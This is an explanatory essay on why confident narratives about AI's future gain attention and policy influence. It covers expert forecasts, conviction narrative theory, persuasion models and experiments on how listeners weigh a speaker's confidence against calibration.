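# Why confident stories about AI gain influence when the future is uncertain

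## What is a confident narrative, and how can its influence be measured?

A confident narrative is a causal story about the future, told with so little visible doubt that one outcome seems settled. Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) contains many of them. Company executives predict that AI will remake the economy within a few years, some safety advocates predict that it will escape human control and kill everyone, and some sceptics predict that it will be an expensive disappointment. Such narratives have flourished since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They often draw more notice, and more response from governments, than accounts whose writers set out several possible outcomes and admit that they do not know which will happen.

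Researchers in several fields have studied why confident stories gain influence. Psychologists test whether listeners trust speakers who sound sure, sociologists of technology trace how promises about an invention attract money and talent to it, and political scientists study how busy lawmakers decide which problems deserve their time. All of them need to define "narrative" and "confidence", and to show that confidence, rather than something that usually comes with it, caused the influence.

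### Narratives, forecasts and scenarios

A narrative links events by cause. For example, AI systems learn to write better AI systems, those write better ones still, and people lose the ability to steer the result. A narrative doesn't have to include a date or a probability. A forecast gives a probability or a date for an event that someone can later check, with or without a story about how it will happen. One forecast is that there is an even chance of AI completing eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by 2030. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for people to prepare for it, whether or not its writer thinks it likely.

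RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that officials should use forecasts about AI as if they were scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report that language models mostly drafted under human direction). In practice, a single work can mix forecast and scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes AI 2027 as a detailed scenario, but it also contains numerical predictions and tells a gripping story. A reader who remembers the story but forgets that it was one possibility among several has turned a scenario into a confident narrative, even if its writers did nothing to encourage this.

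### Four ways of sounding sure

People who call a claim "confident" may have any of four things in mind, and the four come apart easily.

Confidence can mean stating a high probability. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Both are very confident in opposite conclusions. Confidence can also mean giving a precise date or number. In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected human-level AI in four to five years, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, expected it in two to three. A precise forecast can still have a low probability, as when someone names an exact year but gives it a one in ten chance.

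Tone is separate from both. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, compares a protest group's poster, which warns in capitals that AI will kill us all, with a long post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris put at perhaps 20% the chance that AI would end normal life for his readers within a year, by killing or enslaving them or through events such as war. Wennerberg complains that dry qualifiers bury this warning. The poster gives no probability but sounds far more certain. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, by contrast, states an uncertain forecast bluntly. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, writes that there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. On a yes-or-no question, 50% is the least certain forecast possible.

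The last way to sound sure is to leave out the alternatives. When Elon Musk told the British prime minister in 2023 that there would eventually be no jobs, he gave no odds and no date, and he described only one future. Leaving out alternatives is the hardest of the four to notice, because no word in the sentence reveals it, and it does the most to make a forecast feel like a fact.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and the state of expert opinion

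A life insurer does not know which of its customers will die this year, but it has a list of possible outcomes and good figures for how often each occurs. Economists call this risk. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the odds, or even on the list of possible outcomes. A clear current example is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one again. AI companies have begun to pursue it, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

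Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but forecasters define it in different ways. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Small changes in definition can change the forecast dates a lot. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, rephrasing the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

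Agreeing on definitions would not end the dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, belong to the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides the best recent measurements of expert opinion. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Its strict definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel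 would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

The middle half of the forecast spans 26 years, a wide range that describes a typical expert's own doubt. Medians also hide how much experts disagree with one another. In the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 survey of foreign policy specialists, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 46% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Few took a position in between. The think tank's analysts attributed the split to disagreement over whether progress will keep requiring ever more computing power or new methods will make it cheap. Many leaders of AI companies hold the first view. Segal writes in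 *The AI Balance of Power* that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers doubt it.

The effects on work and daily life are no clearer. The panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, 11% with the rise of humans, and 30% with credit cards or below.

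Forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend mostly on how fast the forecaster assumes AI will progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated in May and June the chance that AI causes a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The question covers deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, so the estimates are only a rough guide to the risk from loss of control. They also don't show what researchers worry about from day to day. For the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their greatest worry, and existential risk did not dominate the answers. Sandle's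 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People can agree on that and still give very different odds of catastrophe.

### Confident stories from every camp

In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied how prominent commentators talk about AI. They collected 31 English-language blog posts, interviews, manifestos, articles and papers, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed thirteen as the work of enthusiasts, ten as the work of "catastrophists", and five as the work of critics who attack both groups and write about the harm that existing systems do. The other three presented mixed views. The researchers read the texts closely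 for recurring themes, checked the technical claims against AI research, and examined the politics that each theme implied.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found that both enthusiasts and catastrophists described history as accelerating in a straight line towards a single break with the past, which enthusiasts saw as salvation and catastrophists as damnation. The researchers argue that such talk makes one future look like the only one, lends authority to whoever claims to foresee it, and leaves little room for slow democratic choice. The critics did not believe in a single future, but they shared the sense of urgency and called for immediate action against the exploitation they already saw in AI companies.

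The study shows that confident stories about the future came from opposite sides of the argument. It cannot show that confidence made them popular, because the team picked texts that were already widely reported and cited, which excluded any hedged essay that nobody noticed. The charge of false certainty also fits some texts in the sample better than others. The one-sentence statement that AI experts signed in 2023, for example, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction" and gave no odds. The technical check is also out of date. The team cited the difficulties that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had with arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems, and judged machines "for now at least" far from replicating human intelligence. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

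### Attention, belief and policy uptake

Influence has at least three levels. The easiest to count is attention, which means that people notice a story. One post in the thread where the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. But view counts include people who scoff at a story. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why activists who fear extinction and activists who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. They evidently knew the extinction story well, but it had not persuaded them.

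A narrative influences belief when it changes people's minds. Polls measure current opinion. For example, 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to the AP-NORC survey in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A single poll can't show who changed their mind, but surveying the same people twice can. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a question about AI's importance in 2040. Over nine months, the average rating on a ten-point scale rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and barely changed among the general public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Even repeated surveys like this don't show what caused a change.

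Policy uptake means that governments act. In June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export-control directive that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Such an act is easy to identify because it has a date and an author, but it is much harder to trace to a particular story, since officials also respond to intelligence, lobbying and one another.

Writers on hype seldom say what they are comparing a story's influence with when they call it outsized. They might be comparing it with the evidence available when the story began to spread. A claim that AGI will certainly arrive in three years goes beyond the evidence if informed forecasters' estimates range over decades, even if the claim turns out to be true.

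They might instead mean later accuracy, which can give a different verdict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected too little and AI experts somewhat too little. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly. A reader who expected what they promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen would have done well. By this measure, the executives' stories about pace deserved their audience more than critics allowed. Todd scored predictions about capability over one short and unusually fast period, so the result does not carry over to their claims about jobs or safety. Accuracy also differs from calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a speaker turns out right. A well-calibrated forecaster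 who gives 70% to each of a hundred events should see about seventy of them happen, so a single correct forecast is not enough to judge calibration.

The effect of a story's confidence is the difference between how an audience responds to it and how the same audience would have responded, on the same day, if the same speaker had presented the same evidence with the doubts left in. Wennerberg's poster and Shlegeris's post do not allow this comparison because they differ in author, length and audience as well as in tone. An experimenter can create both versions of a story, but in politics a story is told once, so there is no hedged version to compare it with.

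### Four rival explanations

Anyone who credits a story's success to its confidence therefore has to deal with four other explanations.

A confident story may gain influence because it is true and events keep confirming it. If so, a hedged account of the same facts should gain influence too. If the hedged account remains little known, truth alone doesn't explain the confident story's influence.

A confident story may gain influence because of the teller's position. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the French company Mistral joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit in June 2026, and they would have been invited whether they spoke boldly or cautiously. Researchers who had surveyed AI scientists complained that the range of views in the field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025). Their complaint is about power, and confidence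 may be incidental to it. The test of whether confidence matters is whether the same person gets less attention when hedging.

A story may gain influence because of good timing. More than 70% of the Council on Foreign Relations respondents thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in how governments control the technology. A warning that people ignored one year might reach a parliament the next, with its wording unchanged, because something had happened in between. The natural way to check for this is to compare the story's influence with that of its earlier tellings.

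Finally, a story may gain influence because someone promoted it well. The policy researcher John Howard argues in *Deep thinking needed on AI, not shallow predictions* (Pearls and Irritations) that technology companies promise transformation to attract investment, and that consulting firms project productivity gains to sell services. Advertising, press officers and friendly newspapers can spread even a dull story widely. These explanations usually apply together. A chief executive with inside knowledge who speaks in the week of a product launch, with a publicity department behind him, has all four advantages even if he doesn't sound confident.

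Ordinary readers have no way to separate these, and many ask whom to trust instead. A columnist at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, described trying this in an October 2026 column, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. He had written sceptically about the people behind the warnings of extinction, and a friend replied that odd people can still be right and sent him a RAND report (not the one by Sarma and colleagues). The report recommended putting safety first and leaving decisions to accountable public institutions, which he thought sensible. But when he read the footnotes, he found that they overwhelmingly led back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and institutes close to them, the same people whose judgement he had set out to check.

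The columnist concluded that he did not know which narrators were reliable. His method has a weakness, since a claim can be true even when he finds its source's values repellent. But he learned from the footnotes that a report from an old and respected institution, which had looked like a second opinion, largely repeated the first on the points he cared about. The state of the literature makes such repetition hard to avoid. Sarma and colleagues note that most work on forecasting AI appears on research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms, and seldom in indexed journals, and that the influential models still lack independent validation. The columnist could offer his readers a principle about public control of dangerous technology, but he could tell them nothing about how likely the danger was.

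## Why do people act on a story when they cannot calculate the odds?

People have to make decisions about AI before anyone can tell them how likely its outcomes are. A minister has to approve or refuse a data centre this year, and a student has to choose a degree. The standard theory of rational choice gives them little help because it requires probabilities they do not have.

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, illustrate the standard theory of decision-making with a burglar outside a house. He thinks he has a 20% chance of getting caught and an 80% chance of getting away, and he values being caught at −8 and getting away at +3. His expected value is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = +0.8, which is positive, so he breaks in. This calculation works only if he knows the odds and can measure every outcome on one scale. Under deep uncertainty, which Johnson and colleagues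 call "radical uncertainty", nobody can calculate the odds. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King give the wheel as an example, because somebody would have had to invent it before anyone could work out the probability of its invention.

### From a story to a decision

According to conviction narrative theory, people who cannot calculate the odds use a story to sum up the evidence and choose based on how they feel about where the story leads. One example in the paper on the theory is a widow who hears a noise in the night.

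She first tries to explain the noise, which could be a burglar or a cat. She doesn't know the odds of either, so she relies on rules of thumb. She favours an explanation that is simple, that covers most of what she noticed, or that resembles something she already knows. She adopts the story that feels right, hardly aware that she is applying these rules.

Then she uses the story to predict what would happen. If there is a burglar and she stays in bed, she loses her valuables. If she goes to look, he may attack her, but if she takes a baseball bat, she may frighten him off. She imagines a single future for each choice instead of weighing several possible futures by their odds.

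This step does the most to explain the appeal of confident narratives, and it has good experimental support. In one of Johnson's earlier studies, participants predicted market prices after learning that one government policy was likelier than another. In one version, they were told the odds were 75% and 25%. Their predictions changed a great deal when the experimenters changed the effect of the likelier policy, but not at all when they changed the effect of the less likely one, which should have counted for a quarter of the answer. Participants had treated a 75% chance as a certainty. Listeners can therefore turn a hedged forecast into a confident narrative on their own.

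People do keep a less likely possibility in mind when it involves danger or a moral wrong, and expertise in a subject may help too. So a listener who would forget a 10% chance of a disappointing product could still remember a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. This is an inference, since the study participants were judging things like share prices, not AI.

In the next step of the theory, people choose according to how they feel about the futures they imagine. The widow dreads one future and can bear another, so she moves towards the one she can bear. To test this, Johnson and Tuckett asked participants to predict the share prices of invented companies. Some participants read good or bad news. According to financial theory, this news should have made no further difference because it came out before the latest price. Participants expected a rise of 4.3% over two weeks without news, a rise of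 10.1% with good news and a fall of 5.9% with bad news. Higher forecasts went with more attraction to the shares, and these feelings in turn guided what participants chose to invest in.

Finally, people need to stick with a decision when they have doubts. Tuckett interviewed 52 experienced money managers in 2007 and 2011. One of them, who invested $35 billion, complained that people who wait until everything is clear miss most of the profit. About 90% of the managers told at least one story about an exceptional opportunity, and 88% told at least one in which they raised a worry and then answered it, for instance by pointing to a company's competent management. Johnson and colleagues think such conviction is healthy when people treat their story as provisional and keep looking for evidence against it, but dangerous when they avoid that evidence. The researchers accept that the interviews can't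 show that the stories caused the trades, because the managers were explaining decisions they had already made.

### Objections to the theory

The journal printed 27 commentaries alongside the paper. The deepest disagreement was over whether radical uncertainty exists. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, argued that if one story convinces a person more than another, that person must already have judged its predictions more probable, perhaps without noticing. In his equations, people favour the action they expect to bring results close to their goals with little ambiguity, and they feel good when new observations raise their confidence in the plan. If Solms is right, the widow does calculate the odds, but unconsciously.

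Johnson and colleagues replied that people can rank possibilities without having odds for them. Someone who glances at two bags of marbles can tell which is more likely to yield a black one without knowing how many marbles either contains. They accept that unconscious probabilities may explain how people see and move, because the physical world is fairly stable, but not how people cope with an economy that changes as they act in it. They also pointed to experiments like the one on prices, in which participants ignored the 25% possibility. Those results count against Solms's description of how people think, but they don't settle whether the odds exist, because some participants were shown the odds and still ignored the smaller one.

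In *Psychological frameworks augment even classical decision theories* (2023), Ford and Kay argue that classical decision theory assumes so little about psychology that it need not conflict with an account of how people use stories. Johnson and colleagues replied that economists and policymakers treat the theory as an account of psychology anyway.

Jarno Tuominen, a psychologist, argued that the definition of "narrative" is too broad to test. If the word were replaced with "reflective consciousness", he wrote, the definition would come close to existing accounts of consciousness in general. He also noted that the theory leaves out another option, which is that people who don't understand a situation can prod it and see what happens, as infants do. A government that is unsure about AI can do the same by running a trial before it settles on a story.

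Nick Chater suspected that people make up their stories afterwards to justify what they have done. Johnson and colleagues replied that people do this too, but that in many experiments, changing one part of a story, such as its cause or whether the news is good, changed what participants went on to decide. Several commentators objected that the theory does not explain where stories come from, and Johnson and colleagues mostly conceded this. People get many of their stories from their families, their history and the people around them. The stories that spread are the ones people remember and repeat, which may not be the ones that serve them well.

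### Beckert's fictional expectations

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert calls the expectations that guide investors, inventors and consumers "fictional". He means that people cannot check these expectations when they make a decision, and that they act as if the future they picture will come about, much as readers go along with the world of a novel. He does not mean that the expectations are false. Readers know that the novel is invented and risk nothing by believing in it, whereas investors stake money on the future they picture and have to revise it when events go another way.

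Beckert includes economic forecasts among these fictions. When the future is uncertain, a forecast can make one picture of it credible enough to act on, though it cannot reveal what will happen. Johnson and colleagues borrow from Beckert and Richard Bronk the related idea that a story can contain a "calculative device", such as a formula that a gambler decides to trust. A chart that extends the recent growth of AI capabilities to 2030 is such a device. Even if the arithmetic is perfect, the decision to extend the line is part of the story.

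If the evidence supports more than one expectation, companies and governments have good reason to compete to influence which one other people hold. Beckert supports his argument with cases ranging from money and credit to new technology. These show that imagined futures are present in large economic decisions, but they cannot establish that investors would have decided differently if they had heard a different story.

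### Why a tailored account can beat an honest one

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, describe mathematically how one interpretation of the facts replaces another. In their model, the speaker and listener know the same facts, and the speaker offers only a way to interpret them. The listener starts with their own interpretation, the default, and switches to the speaker's if it makes the known facts more likely. They call that likelihood the "fit".

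In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow by nature, and the record so far is two quick years followed by a sluggish one. By default, the listener treats any single year as weak evidence that points the right way (quick if progress is fast, sluggish if it is slow) 60% of the time.

A believer in fast progress reads the record differently, arguing that the first two years were informative and point the right way 90% of the time, while the third was a coin toss. A sceptic argues that the early gains were easy, so the first two years had a 90% chance of being quick whether underlying progress was fast or slow, and that the third year is the informative one, pointing the right way 90% of the time.

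| Account | Chance of this record if progress is fast | Chance of this record if progress is slow | Fit (the average of the two) | Belief in fast progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Believer | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.205 | 99% |
| Sceptic | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.405 | 10% |

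The belief in the last column is the chance of the record if progress is fast, divided by the sum of its chances if progress is fast and if it is slow. Both speakers' stories fit the record better than the default does, so from the same three years, a listener who hears only the believer ends up 99% sure of fast progress, and one who hears only the sceptic ends up 90% sure of slow progress.

The default account loses to a story told after the fact because it is cautious. With two possible outcomes each year, three years can turn out in eight ways, and treating every year as a coin toss gives each a probability of 0.125. The default gives the record that occurred a probability of 0.12, which is no better. Someone who speaks afterwards can concentrate the probability on that record, while the default also had to allow for records that never happened.

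A listener who hears both speakers should side with the sceptic, whose fit is higher. But the believer can reply that quick years are 95% reliable and that a lull follows a spurt 90% of the time, whatever the underlying pace. That raises the believer's fit to 0.407, just above the sceptic's, and raises belief in fast progress to more than 99%.

A persuader can move a listener only so far. No record can have a chance above 1, so with even starting odds the belief in fast progress can never exceed 0.5 divided by the fit. If the listener's own account already gave the record a chance of 0.9, a persuader's account would have to fit at least as well, so it could not push that belief past 56%. Ambiguous records leave room for both camps because the listener's default account explains them badly, and almost any tailored reading does better. Persuaders who keep trying to outdo each other face the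 same limit. The best possible fit, 1, requires an account in which the record was certain to look like this whether or not progress is fast, and that account leaves the listener at 50:50. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this is why people's beliefs generally look stubborn even though a single persuader can move them a long way.

More evidence doesn't necessarily protect people from a misleading story. In one example from economists, an entrepreneur has had two failures followed by three successes, and an investor is judging the next venture. The true account is that the chance of success has been the same throughout, which makes the record 1.7% likely and the next success 57% likely. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three ventures count. The investor believes this account because it makes the record more likely, at 8.3%, and it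 puts the chance of another success at 80%. A longer history would only give the entrepreneur more points at which to claim that things changed. Evidence that everyone has to interpret the same way does restrain a persuader.

Listeners in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's basic model can judge an account but cannot devise one, and they never ask how many other accounts the speaker could have fitted to the known record. The main results held in versions where listeners distrust speakers with a stake in the outcome or average several accounts. Listeners in the basic model also ignore how sure a speaker sounds, so the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge, would have to be a separate effect.

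### What happens when people hear stories in experiments

In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2023) tested whether a false causal story can change what people do when they can see the correct data. Participants saw small tables with a choice (blue or green), a payoff (high or low) and a third variable, X (on or off). In the main table, the choice had no effect on the payoff, which was high half the time either way. But X was on only in rows where the choice was blue and the payoff was high.

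That pattern allowed the researchers to offer a misleading story made of true statements. The story was that X is on only when the choice is blue, and the payoff is always high when X is on, so participants should choose blue more often. A participant who believes that blue works through X will reason that blue turns X on half the time, which guarantees a high payoff, and that the payoff is high in a third of the rows where X is off. This puts blue's chance of a high payoff at ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔, when the true figure is ½. Participants set how often to choose blue, and moving away from half cost them money. Someone who understood the table would choose blue 50% of the time, and someone who fully believed the story would choose it 75% of the time. The researchers also built a story in favour of green from the same table.

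Both stories moved participants in the predicted direction, though not as far as the theory implied. The story for blue worked even in a second set of tables, where blue made a high payoff less likely.

Two of the findings cast doubt on the idea that people are persuaded by the story form itself. A bare instruction to choose blue more often had almost as much effect as the causal story for blue, apparently because participants who received the hint found the pattern themselves. And participants who saw both stories settled somewhere in between, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's basic model assumes they would pick the better one. Even a summary that gave the right answer moved them only part of the way back towards it. If people treated AI forecasts like this, an audience that heard both a believer and a sceptic would move towards the middle rather than divide into camps. But the researchers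 chose colours and symbols so that nobody would have prior opinions, and people who listen to arguments about AI often have them.

Charles and Kendall also asked participants to write advice for later participants, and paid them according to how often readers found it helpful. Sound advice was the most common kind, but some participants wrote false causal stories. Nobody had a reason to deceive, and these participants' own choices suggest that they believed their stories. Readers were most likely to call advice helpful when it told a story in which the choice worked through X.

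Other experiments study stories in a different sense. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) defines a story as a piece of data, a concrete account of one event, and a narrative as a way of interpreting data. The results therefore apply more directly to the vivid cases people use to support a narrative about AI than to the narrative itself.

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compares how long statistics and stories influence beliefs. Participants read either statistics summarizing many reviews of a fictional product or an account of one customer's experience, then judged the product immediately and again a day later. The statistics changed beliefs more at first, but after a day their effect had shrunk by 73%, compared with 32% for the stories, because participants recalled the stories more easily. The study covered only one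 day, so it does not show whether this difference persists over the months a government takes to draft a law.

Stories can also keep influencing people after they are discredited. In Musolff and colleagues' experiment, 1,500 people estimated what share of analysts rated an invented company highly. They saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short matching story. In half the cases, they then learned that the verdict was about a different company, so it should not have affected their estimates. The verdict alone still shifted estimates by about 1 percentage point, and the verdict with a story shifted them by 4.2 points. Participants were more confident in the estimates they made after a discredited story, although those estimates were less accurate. About a third of the stories' extra effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. Neutrally worded stories had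 no such effect, so it seems to depend on a story being clearly good or bad news. Four points is a small shift, and an unknown company is a much easier subject than the future of AI.

The experiment closest to politics, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh's *The narrative of policy change* (2023), studied 5,879 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that the government had just made large progress on it. Some watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Others watched the same video followed by an openly fictional five-minute cartoon about a young woman whose dog dies in a heatwave. She helps organise a march, which makes the national news, and a climate bill passes. The cartoon cost about $11,000.

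The information alone very slightly strengthened people's belief that government responds to citizens, by 0.07 standard deviations, and did not change their behavior. The cartoon strengthened that belief by another 0.5 standard deviations, raised donations to climate lobbying groups by 19%, and made people 54% more likely to look for information about marches. These effects largely persisted one to four days later, in a follow-up survey that participants did not connect with the first.

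Everyone who saw the cartoon had also seen the information, and the cartoon argued more fully than the video that ordinary people had won earlier reforms by organising, so the result isn't simply a victory of fiction over fact. Hope and motivation also rose, and the researchers think that both the new beliefs and the feelings contributed. The audience was sympathetic, with 59% Democrats and 9% Republicans, and most were already worried about the climate. A speaker who wants action on AI can't count on so much agreement. The cartoon had no detectable effect on whether participants tried to email Congress, the measure closest to policy. This leaves open how elected officials themselves respond to a story, which other researchers have tested in a field experiment on legislators.

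## Does sounding certain make a speaker more persuasive?

The experiments on stories varied the content of a message but mostly not how certain its author sounded. Psychologists have studied certainty separately, usually with advisers who forecast share prices or guess strangers' weights from photographs. These tasks have little to do with AI, but they let researchers compare speakers who are right equally often and differ only in how much doubt they show.

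### The confidence heuristic

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely several shares were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both pick the right direction for 16 of 24 shares. An adviser who is 67% confident in each pick is perfectly calibrated. One who is 95% confident in each pick would need about 23 correct picks to be calibrated, and anyone who bet at those odds would lose money.

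In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds would have hired that adviser, even though both advisers had called the same number of shares correctly, according to an early report of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The students thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also credited that adviser with more correct calls. Price and Stone concluded that listeners use the confidence heuristic, treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Students who enjoyed hard thinking seemed to lean further towards the overconfident adviser, so laziness may not explain the preference.

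Trusting the more confident speaker works well enough when speakers are honest about their doubts, but it misleads listeners when speakers can gain by sounding surer than they are. Sah, Moore and MacCoun point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) that confidence and accuracy often rose together in earlier studies that let advisers sound as sure as they felt. Listeners in those studies may therefore have been right to follow the more confident adviser.

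In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had participants try to sell advice, either in a market with other sellers or to a single customer. Sellers were overconfident in both settings, and it helped them sell, but those with rivals were more overconfident. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report reposted on the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, describes a version in which buyers wanted help guessing people's weights. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly narrow answers as the game went on. When buyers could only accept or reject a single adviser, the answers did not narrow.

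Sah and colleagues cite 2012 research by Cameron Anderson and others, which found that confident people gain status more easily. If that holds in companies and governments, position and confidence are not fully separate explanations of a speaker's influence, because some people will have reached their position partly by sounding sure.

### When listeners learn that a confident speaker was wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave participants the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident witness more credible, according to the British Psychological Society. The mistake was unrelated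 to the accident, but participants apparently used it to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed in 2008 that listeners assume a speaker is well calibrated, meaning that the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy, until they see evidence about it. Calibration then overrides confidence or accuracy alone. People seem to have to learn to use calibration this way. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children of five and six used confidence and accuracy to evaluate a speaker, but only the adults judged a speaker less favorably when the speaker's confidence did not match their accuracy.

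Sah and colleagues asked what happens when evidence about the speaker is missing or hard to get. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess they received advice from an adviser who, the researchers told them, had seen a full-body picture. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either about 95% or about 30% sure that the weight fell in a particular ten-pound band. This advice was either always right or always wrong by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight each time. For the last five, they revised their guesses after receiving advice without a confidence rating. More accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $100.

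The researchers measured persuasion by how far a participant moved towards the advice:

persuasion = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|

The score measures how far a participant moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 has moved 14 of the 20 pounds, a score of 0.7. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 on average and inaccurate ones 0.54, and the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference. Confidence did affect how credible participants found the adviser, raising an accurate adviser's rating from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowering an inaccurate adviser's from 2.84 to 2.23.

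In the second study, 377 people did a similar task with five photographs. One group learned after every guess whether the adviser had been right. Another group never learned, and a third could find out by giving up one lottery ticket. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| What participants could learn about the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by a confident adviser | Persuasion by an unconfident adviser |
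|---|---|---|
| They learned it free after each guess | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| They could pay to learn it | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| They never learned it | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the top row could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are unlikely to be. When people never learned how accurate the adviser was, they moved their estimates nearly all the way to a confident adviser's figure, and they moved just as far when that figure was wrong.

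The group that could pay for feedback is the closest to a public debate, where anyone can check a forecaster's record but few have the time. Only 44% ever paid. People with an unconfident adviser bought feedback an average of 1.58 times out of five, compared with 0.63 for those with a confident adviser. Confident advisers were both more persuasive and less likely to be checked. Among people who didn't pay, confident advisers scored 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42, but among those who paid, the two scored almost the same. Participants chose whether to pay, though, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

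Calling the others gullible would be too harsh, because a listener with no reason to distrust either adviser should move further towards one who claims to be 95% sure than towards one who claims to be 30% sure. Still, the hedged advice may have been more useful than participants realised. There were fourteen possible bands, so a 30% chance of the right one is about four times better than a random guess.

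Exposed errors mattered less in the weight-guessing market. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong in earlier rounds, but their preference for confidence was stronger. One difference is that Sah and colleagues assigned each participant an adviser, whereas the buyers chose from several and saw mainly the advisers' stated confidence.

### Confident speakers with uncertain forecasts

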